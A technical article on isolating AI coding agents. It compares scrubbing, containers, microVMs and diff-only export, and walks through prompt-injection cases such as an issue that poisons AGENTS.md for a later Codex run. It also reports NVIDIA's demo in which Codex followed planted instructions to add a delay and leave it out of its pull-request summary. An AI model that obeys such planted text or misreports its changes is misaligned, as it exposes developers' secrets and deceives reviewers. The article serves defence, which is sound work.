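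1. A stranger opened an issue that contained hostile instructions.
2. The first run of Codex read the issue, and the attacker could get it to write instructions to AGENTS.md.
3. The second run found AGENTS.md in the workspace and loaded it as trusted guidance for the project.

The attacker gained influence over the second run, which Witts reports had more privileges than the run that had read the issue.

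Codex's sandbox protected certain paths from changes, but Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) explains that the list of protected paths depended on assumptions about which files needed protecting. A file that is safe for one run to write may be unsafe for another to follow as instructions. Meged proposes checking whether data is trustworthy when a program uses it, as well as when an earlier program approves it.

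OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs, so the second run no longer starts in the first run's workspace. It also now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). These changes protect OpenAI's repository, but other organisations that run Codex in several passes have to separate the passes themselves. Across the three vendors' agents, Novee found more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it had tested.

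### What each repair guarantees

| Repair | Guarantee if it works correctly | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only configuration paths | Code in the sandbox can't change the listed files | Files missing from the list, and hostile settings already in the repository |
| A fresh workspace for each run | No file left in one run's workspace reaches the next run | Data that travels another way, such as through a shared cache |
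| Exporting only a reviewed diff | Only changes that someone has approved reach the host's files | Flaws that the reviewer misses |
| Rebuilding from source in a clean environment | The finished program contains nothing from the sandbox's build products or caches | Flaws in the source code, its dependencies or the build tools |

Making certain paths read-only is the easiest fix to add to an existing sandbox, but it's easy to miss some that need protection. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which confines the whole Claude Code process, blocks changes to Git's hooks, the project's list of MCP servers and several other files in the project's top-level directory. On macOS, it checks each write, so the rules also cover repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files only at launch and doesn't protect anything created later.

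The developer must also block writes to any other files that Claude Code loads its configuration from. Otherwise, a sandboxed session could leave behind a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. Anthropic advises developers to review the writable paths after an unattended run, and on Linux to review everything the session created.

*CVE-2026-25725* (CVE Reports, 2026) describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which failed to protect the project's settings file if that file didn't exist at start-up. Code inside the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which then ran on the host at the start of the next session. A rule that protects a file has to cover its location even when the file doesn't exist yet.

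Read-only paths suit the developer's private project, whose settings the developer already trusts. They are less useful for the stranger's library because they leave in place any hostile settings that came with it.

With a fresh workspace, nobody has to predict which files might be dangerous, because none of them survive. For the same reason, OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the documentation for running Codex in GitHub's automated jobs, recommends making Codex the last step in a job, so that later steps can't inherit its changes. However, a fresh workspace only prevents workspace files from carrying over. If the first run's answer becomes part of the second run's prompt, it can still carry hostile instructions. It is safer to limit the answer to something another program can check, such as a list of issue numbers.

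A Git diff omits Git's own settings and any ignored files, which usually include installed packages and build products. If the agent works on a private copy and only the diff leaves the sandbox, all of these stay inside. In a shared folder, they are already on the developer's laptop, whether or not the developer has looked at them.

The program that produces the diff must not trust the copy's Git settings. Trusting them caused one of the flaws in Docker Sandboxes. The reviewer has to treat changes to settings, lockfiles and instruction files as changes to code, and should reject compiled files that nobody can read.

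GitHub has automated part of this process for agents that run in its own service. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the system, Agentic Workflows, which separates the agent's open-ended work from execution under explicit permissions. According to an overview by htekdev, the system holds every change the agent wants to make, checks it with fixed filters and an AI model, and then applies it through separate jobs with limited permissions. A fixed filter can guarantee, for example, that a patch touches only certain folders. The AI model may catch a harmful patch that passes the filters, but its approval doesn't guarantee that a patch is safe.

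Rebuilding from source avoids reusing compiled files and caches from the sandbox. The developer takes the reviewed source and lockfile to a new environment, downloads the dependencies again and builds the program with trusted tools. This build also needs a sandbox. It should start with an empty cache, because an altered build result cached in the old sandbox could otherwise end up in the new program.

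The developer doesn't need any files back from the library's own tests and can delete the workspace once they finish. The agent still reads the printed results, which could contain a prompt injection, but no program on the laptop will load a file that the tests left behind. When the agent adapts the private project, the developer should export only a diff, review it and rebuild from the result.

### A perfect sandbox and a flawed patch

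Suppose that the sandbox has no flaws at all and returns only a diff. The diff could still contain a concealed flaw, such as a login check that accepts one extra password. No isolation mechanism can prevent this, for a reason that takes three premises:

1. Isolation restricts which files, network addresses and other resources code can use.
2. The sandbox has to let the agent write a patch, because that is the purpose of the task.
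3. The agent needs the same access to write a harmful patch as to write a good one, and the two may differ by a single character.

Access rules therefore can't distinguish the two patches. Someone has to judge what the code will do later, on another machine and with different data. A microVM doesn't help, because the flaw leaves the sandbox as ordinary text in a file that the developer asked for.

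NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration that came close to this limit case. NVIDIA's security testers gave Codex a simple program that depended on a malicious library, with the agent's internet access turned off. The library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave the change out of its summary of the pull request.

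OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. That is reasonable as far as access is concerned, since a hostile library that can write to the project could edit the source code directly. But the attack also moved the harmful behavior from the library into the developer's own code, so removing the library afterwards would not remove the delay.

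Codex left the delay out of its summary, but a reviewer could have found it by reading the diff. The developer should therefore review the changed lines rather than rely on the agent's description of them. A short patch helps because a reviewer can ask why each line is there. But a competent attacker would choose something less obvious than a five-minute delay, such as a missing permission check that looks like an ordinary mistake.

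People also approve harmful things without noticing. Most of Anthropic's paid testers did so with dangerous commands. Reviewing a patch is a different task, and reviewers may be more careful with code they will have to maintain, but the testers' mistakes are a reason not to treat approval as proof that a patch is safe.

Testing can find flaws that a reader misses, but it shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tested. If a back door opens for one particular 64-bit number, a computer trying a million numbers per second would need about 585,000 years to try all of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. A coverage tool, which records which lines ran during the tests, might reveal the back door sooner by showing that some of its code never ran, but it can't show that a necessary security check is missing from the patch.

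The stranger wrote the library's tests, so passing them is weak evidence that the library isn't malicious. Hostile code running alongside the tests may also be able to change their results. The developer should check that the exported patch doesn't weaken the tests, then run trusted tests on it in a fresh sandbox. Even then, many of the tests run in the same process as the patched code, so a pass doesn't rule out that the code faked the result.

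If a flaw gets through review and testing, the finished program's permissions limit the harm the flaw can do. A program that only reformats text doesn't need network access, and if the developer runs it without any, a back door in it can't contact an attacker directly. A login system has to read passwords and let users in, so a flaw in its login check can do serious harm with permissions the system needs to work.

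## The defences compared on one machine

Suppose that a test file in the stranger's library contains code written to steal or damage whatever it can reach. The agent runs that file on the example machine in five configurations:

1. Scrubbing alone: the tests run under the developer's account and inherit only PATH and HOME.
2. Scrubbing with install scripts disabled: npm also skips every install script.
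3. Open container: the tests run in a Docker container with default settings, a trusted image, an open network and access to the private project's folder.
4. Offline container: the same container loses its network connection before the tests start.
5. MicroVM: the tests run in a microVM that holds no secrets. It downloads the dependencies first, then goes offline and receives a copy of the private project. Only a diff that the developer has approved comes back.

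In all five configurations, the agent itself runs on the laptop and holds the cloud key, the database password and the model key in its environment variables. The project folder contains no copies of secrets. Install scripts and Git dependencies are disabled from the second configuration onwards. The table shows what the test can do directly if every component works correctly. "Send" means the test can deliver the asset to an attacker over the network.

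| Asset | Scrubbing alone | Scrubbing, no install scripts | Open container | Offline container | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Read, send | Read, send | No access | No access | No access |
| Database password | Read, send | Read, send | No access | No access | No access |
| Package-registry token | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | No access | No access | No access |
| SSH agent socket | Use | Use | No access | No access | No access |
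| Model API key | Read, send | Read, send | No access | No access | No access |
| Private source code | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | Read, change | Read and change a copy |
| Integrity of the host's files | Read, change, send | Read, change, send | Change indirectly | Change indirectly | No access before approval |

The results in the table come from reasoning about how each mechanism works, not from an experiment. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on a shared benchmark, so there is little measured evidence to check them against.

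### Why the results change

Disabling install scripts changes nothing in the table because the hostile code is in a test, which runs after installation. Even with a scrubbed environment, the test can still read the agent's environment, open the registry token's file and connect to the SSH socket, because it runs under the developer's account.

Moving the tests into the open container changes six of the seven results. The container has its own environment variables, process list and file system, so the tests can't read the agent's three secrets, open the registry token, reach the SSH socket or directly change the laptop's start-up files and tools.

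The private source code is no safer, because the container shares the project folder and can connect to any server. The test can also plant a file or setting in the shared folder. If a program on the laptop later runs or acts on it, the test could reach the host's files and secrets, so "No access" in the two container columns holds only until that happens.

Disconnecting the container before the tests run stops the test from sending the private code, but not from reading or changing it. The script-disabling flag does matter here, because without it a hostile install script could send the code before the container is disconnected.

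The microVM improves the last two results because the test works on a copy and only an approved diff returns. A container used the same way would get the same results. The microVM's separate kernel makes no difference in this table because the host's kernel is assumed to work.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, distinguishes two boundaries that explain much of this pattern. The first protects the host from code in the sandbox. The second prevents data in the sandbox from being sent elsewhere and protects outside machines from the sandbox. The container with network access has only the first boundary, and disconnecting it from the network adds the second.

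Many developers may have neither. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited people through his own professional network, a startup community and his university, and describes the results as anecdotal.

### A working version of the fifth configuration

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that resembles the microVM configuration. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card and can communicate only through a few channels to a program on the host. That program handles commands, connections and the returned patch. A separate program, the signer, allows or refuses each request and signs a record of the decision.

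Box builds the workspace from a copy of the project without Git's own folder or common credential files, such as .env. This would help if the private project contained a copy of the database password, which both containers would expose. When the job ends, Box checks the patch file by file before writing anything to the project. Changes to some sensitive files, such as editor tasks and automated GitHub jobs, need explicit consent. Ghosh's list of these files doesn't include AGENTS.md or Claude Code's project settings, so a developer has to check those for changes during review.

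The agent runs inside the microVM and needs a connection to its model. A hostile test can try to use the same connection. Ghosh acknowledges that Box controls which hosts the agent can contact but not what it sends them, so private code could still leave through a permitted host. Keeping the agent outside the microVM, as in the example, lets the tests run with no connection.

Ghosh reports that Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one confirming that the microVM had no network interface. Feeding its components malformed input revealed nine problems, which he fixed. These are a developer's tests of the first version of his own tool. They show that the features work, but provide little evidence of how well Box would resist a skilled attacker.

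### When layers fail together

Adding a second layer helps most when the two layers fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating each layer. The chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but still 1 in 100 if the same flaw defeats both.

The offline container's file and network limits both depend on the host's kernel. A test that takes over that kernel can read the registry token and restore its own network connection, so removing the connection adds little protection against that attack. In the container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the kernel version visible inside the container was the same as the host's. A kernel flaw that ordinary programs can trigger therefore also applies inside such a container until the host is patched.

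In a microVM with no network card, an attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has no connection, because the restriction is outside that kernel.

Counting layers can therefore mislead. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried adding seven hardening measures to each product, but chose not to rank products of different types by the number applied. In gVisor those measures are the main isolation, whereas in a microVM they supplement a boundary the processor already provides.

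The first two configurations fail because the tests run under the developer's account. Neither scrubbing the environment nor skipping install scripts restricts which files that account can open. Running the tests under a second account would remove this weakness, provided the file permissions were also correct.

Box has a similar weakness in its simplest setup, where the signer runs under the same account as the rest of Box. Code in the microVM can't reach the signing key, but any other process under that account could forge a record. So an attacker who escaped into the account might be able to falsify the evidence of the escape. Ghosh's stronger setups give the signer its own account and have a second machine witness the records.

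Layers can also share a credential. If the developer uses one powerful token in several sandboxes, an attacker who steals it from the weakest one can access everything the token allows, however strong the others are.

Disabling install scripts and running the tests without network access complement each other, since neither alone would keep the private code in the container.

Podala Narasimha deliberately duplicates some rules for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. A gateway checks each request, and the cluster's own control software checks the resulting change. Either check can block a hijacked agent's attempt to shut down a service. He reports no measurements, and he warns that rules spread across many tools can become inconsistent.

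Even independent enforcement doesn't help if one person makes the same mistake in both places. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes the policy's author is honest, and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy. A developer who shares the home directory with the microVM exposes the registry token, however well the virtualisation works.

### The Agents Rule of Two

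Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check a configuration before looking at its mechanisms. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, lists three properties an agent can have:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a job needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as human approval. Meta's reasoning is that a serious attack usually requires all three, because the attacker has to take control of the agent through hostile input, use it to reach something valuable, and then make it send the data out or make a harmful change.

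Meta based the rule partly on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's version also covers changes of state, such as deleting files, which can do harm without sending data anywhere.

The next table shows the rule applied to the five configurations, assuming that the agent's own file and web tools have the same limits as the tests and that the model's provider is a trusted recipient.

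| Configuration | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | External action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing, with or without install scripts | Yes | Yes, including credentials | Yes | Breaks the rule |
| Open container | Yes | Yes, private code | Yes | Breaks the rule |
| Offline container | Yes | Yes, private code | Yes, it changes the project on the laptop | Breaks the rule |
| MicroVM | Yes | Yes, private code | Only after approval | Meets the rule |

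The offline container fails Meta's version of the rule because the test can plant files that programs on the laptop later use. It would pass if the rule covered only communication.

All five configurations fail if the agent's own tools are unrestricted. Whatever limits apply to the hostile test, the agent still reads its output, works under the developer's account and can use the network. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that the software connecting a model to its tools does not itself provide isolation.

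Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session, provided the change goes only one way. For example, it can start with internet access and no private data, then disconnect before it accesses internal systems. The microVM's two-phase installation follows this pattern. Reconnecting the microVM to the internet after the private project has arrived would break the rule.

The rule has two weaknesses for this kind of work. The first is that a configuration can meet it and still be unsafe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's addition of state changes, but added a correction that untrusted input and the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data. A microVM that held only the public library and had an open network would meet the rule, but a hostile test could use it to attack other machines.

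Second, approval limits only the step that somebody approves. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts a message. A person can stop the message, but the agent has already read the records and could still disclose them through another permitted route. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request blindly, and a developer could approve the microVM's diff without checking it.

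The coding agent in Meta's example avoids untrusted input by filtering data by author. An agent that tests a stranger's code can't do this, so the developer has to restrict one of the other two properties.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a list of sandbox controls in January 2026. NVIDIA calls three of them mandatory because they block the most serious attacks possible through prompt injection, and recommends six more. The last column compares each control with the results on the example machine.

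| Control | NVIDIA's category | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict outgoing connections | Mandatory | Agrees: disconnecting the container keeps the private code in |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Agrees: this protects the host's files from direct changes |
| Block writes to configuration files | Mandatory | Agrees: this closes much of the indirect route to the host |
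| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Should be mandatory on a laptop that holds secrets |
| Keep secrets out and supply only what the task needs | Recommended | Should be mandatory for the same reason |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Would limit what planted files could do |
| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Matters when the host's kernel has a flaw |
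| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Not tested, since the example allows no exceptions |
| Discard or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Not tested, since the example covers one session |

With only the three mandatory controls in place, the test could still read the registry token and any secrets it inherited, and send them to a permitted host. NVIDIA itself says that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls, which is a good argument for making both controls on reading mandatory.

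NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, draws on six months of testing and lists plaintext secrets as one of four common failures. Its recommendations, in rough order of importance, are to control who can use the agent, run commands in a sandbox, restrict outgoing connections and protect secrets.

The testers' experience supports ranking secrets higher. Even where network controls stopped them from sending credentials out directly, they could often persuade an agent to reveal the credentials in its chat.

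The July ranking only partly applies to a developer's laptop. Most of the agents NVIDIA assessed took instructions through a chat service, and some accepted them from anyone on the company's network, so access control ranked first. The agent on a laptop has one legitimate user, and the hostile input arrives in the repository.

NVIDIA's January list also excludes the risk of inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA considers the user's responsibility. A developer who followed the whole list would still need to review the returned patch.

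### Claims that outrun their guarantees

A claim about any of these defences can go further than the defence does in four ways:

1. It covers one tool but describes the whole agent. Claude Code's scrubbing protected the model key from Bash commands, while its Read tool could still open the key.
2. It covers one resource but describes all of them. Docker's sandboxes gave the agent no path to the host's Docker daemon, but the announcement said "no path back to the host".
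3. It assumes the best settings but describes the default. Anthropic said that a compromised Claude Code couldn't steal SSH keys, although sandboxed commands could read the keys by default.
4. It reports fewer attacks but describes prevention. Calling ignore-scripts a defence that prevents malicious packages would be an example, since it would have fully stopped only 21.2% of the malicious versions that Guo and colleagues collected.

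An accurate claim states the condition, the effect and what remains possible.

| Defence | Accurate claim |
|---|---|
| Environment scrubbing | If the filter matches a variable and nothing sets it again, programs that the agent starts don't inherit its value, but they may find another copy. |
| Script-disabling flag | If npm applies the flag and nothing overrides it, npm doesn't run install scripts, but a package's other code can still run. |
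| Process sandbox | If the kernel and the rules are correct, sandboxed commands can use only the files and network addresses that the rules allow, but the agent's other tools may have different limits. |
| Container | If the kernel, runtime and configuration are correct, code inside can't directly read or change host files that the developer hasn't shared, but it can misuse everything the developer has shared. |
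| MicroVM | If the virtualisation and the programs that serve the microVM work correctly, code that controls the guest kernel still can't reach unshared host files, but it can read any secret inside. |
| Egress control | If the sandbox has no other route out, code inside can connect only to permitted destinations, but it may send them anything it can read. |
| Diff-only export | If the export tool works correctly, only changes that the developer has approved reach the project, but an approved change may be harmful. |

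Each claim also needs a product version, because vendors change their defaults. After an update, a developer can put a dummy secret in each place that should be out of reach. The developer can then run a test that tries to read each secret and send it to a server they control. If any secret arrives, the claim is false for that setup, but a failed attempt rules out only the routes tested.
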